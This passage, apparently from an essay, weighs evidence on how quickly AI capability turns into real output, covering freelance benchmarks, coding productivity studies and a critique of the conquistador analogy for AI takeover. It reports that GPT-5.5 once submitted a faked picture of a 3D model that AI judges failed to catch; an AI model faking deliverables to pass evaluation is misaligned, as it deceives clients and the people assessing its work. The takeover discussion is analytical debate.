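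The July test also ran into two of the obstacles that critics describe. The export controls interrupted it when Fable 5 had attempted only 218 projects, although its score would still have been 14.6% if it had failed all the rest. The Center for AI Safety also tried using AI judges instead of people, but Xinzhiyuan reports that the AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of a three-dimensional model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the model itself.

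Human judges took an average of 11 minutes to assess a submission, far less than the freelancers needed to do the work. But the judges had a good finished example to compare it with, which a real client would not have.

Fable 5.2 still failed to match the freelancer on nearly three projects in five, and the freelancer was one competent professional, not the best in the world or a team. Mazeika and colleagues also left out work that involves talking to clients, working in a team or waiting for results, such as tutoring, project management and improving a website's search ranking. A machine that scored 100% could therefore be worse than people at the work where unrecorded knowledge and slow feedback matter most.

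### More code, but few more programs

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks, because AI is already very good at it and companies have adopted AI quickly for this work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that developers later reversed did not rise.

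This shows that a firm can reorganise quickly when its managers insist. But developers can easily increase the number of pull requests by splitting one large change into two. The steady share of reversals is some reassurance about quality, though it would not reveal working code that nobody needed.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. If AI sped up only the coding, these figures would imply that coding had made up about 36% of the work in a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, testing it, and fixing what users complain about. AI helps with some of those steps too, so the true share is uncertain.

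AI can save much more time when the goal is clear. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The goal was clear because a program's speed can be measured directly, unlike whether a new product is worth releasing.

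### Lasting limits or early adjustment?

These studies cover too short a period to show which obstacles will last. The Remote Labor Index provides the clearest case of an obstacle that is shrinking. Scores on the same projects rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, so about two in five of the early failures were due to temporary limits in the agents rather than a permanent limit on automating such work. The remaining failures could still turn out to have either cause.

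Progress on office work also seems broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers for more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found steady improvement across many tasks and little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Their results are preliminary and cover only tasks that a language model could attempt, which excludes nursing, plumbing and most laboratory work.

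The gap between code and releases could close as companies hire more testers, automate testing or reorganise their teams. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because many owners at first replaced the steam engine and kept the old layout. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance site Upwork, suggests that clients are already combining tasks in new ways, and finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. OpenAI sells AI, so it has an interest in showing that AI creates work.

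But the gap might also last. If people have only so much time to try new programs, tripling the number of programs will not triple their use. A study that followed the same companies for several years while they used the same model could help separate these explanations. If releases gradually caught up with coding activity, slow adjustment would be the more likely cause.

The other obstacles differ in how long they are likely to last. A government can lift an export control in weeks, and Waymo's freeway pause was its second of the year, so it had resumed service after the first. A legislature can reduce a drug trial's paperwork, but it cannot shorten the ten years researchers must wait to see how patients' bones age. Researchers may find an early sign of bone loss that makes this wait unnecessary, but they would need some long studies to confirm that the sign is reliable.

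### Better thinking with slow results

In most versions of the objection, a machine could outthink humanity, but this would not bring quick results. If a machine designed a cure that every medical team had failed to find, it would have outthought them on the day it finished the design, even if the trial took eight years and regulatory approval another two.

Human scientists have to wait for trials too, so slow trials narrow the machine's lead without putting people ahead. They also delay the evidence that a design is a cure and not a convincing mistake, so a machine might outthink humanity in medicine for years before anyone could show that it had.

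Missing facts and slow checking damage the scenario more, because they can affect the thinking itself. A scientist learns from failed experiments, but a machine that gets no results back will keep building on its first mistakes. Missing local knowledge also matters for premise 7, because humanity's combined ability includes everything that billions of people notice each day. The machine would need access to much of that before it could surpass them all.

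### The argument from conquest

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even a modest lead in intelligence would overcome practical obstacles. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that groups of people have repeatedly used relatively small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others, as the Spanish conquistadors did. The conquistadors had much the same brains as the people they conquered, so they argue that an AI with a much larger mental advantage should be able to achieve even more. They add that small advantages can compound quickly, and that strong superiority in one or two respects might be enough.

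The Spanish had much more than a small intellectual advantage, though. Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, who had steel swords, horses and cannon. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs joined his siege of the capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521. Smallpox had struck the city the year before and killed much of its population, including the emperor Cuitláhuac.

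Defenders of the argument can reply that some of these advantages came from thinking. Cortés saw that the Aztecs' subjects and rivals resented them, and he exploited that resentment. People also had to invent steel and cannon. But Cortés inherited his weapons from generations of smiths who had learned by trial and error, and he did not plan the smallpox epidemic. Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human power comes from tools therefore fits the conquest at least as well as the view that it comes from intelligence.

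Arguing from a famous victory also leaves out the failures. Norse settlers had iron weapons when they reached North America around 1000, but they soon abandoned their settlement. The Mapuche of southern Chile took up horses and new tactics, and kept the Spanish out of most of their land for more than two centuries. A fair test would count all the encounters in which one side had better technology or planning, and compare the cases where that side also had allies, numbers or immunity to disease with the cases where it did not.

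The conquest of Mexico shows that a well-placed advantage can produce very large results within two years, which counts against the claim that social change must always be slow. But Cortés was there in person with an army. A machine that only answers questions would depend on people to act, and they would have to understand its advice, believe it and be able to pay for carrying it out.
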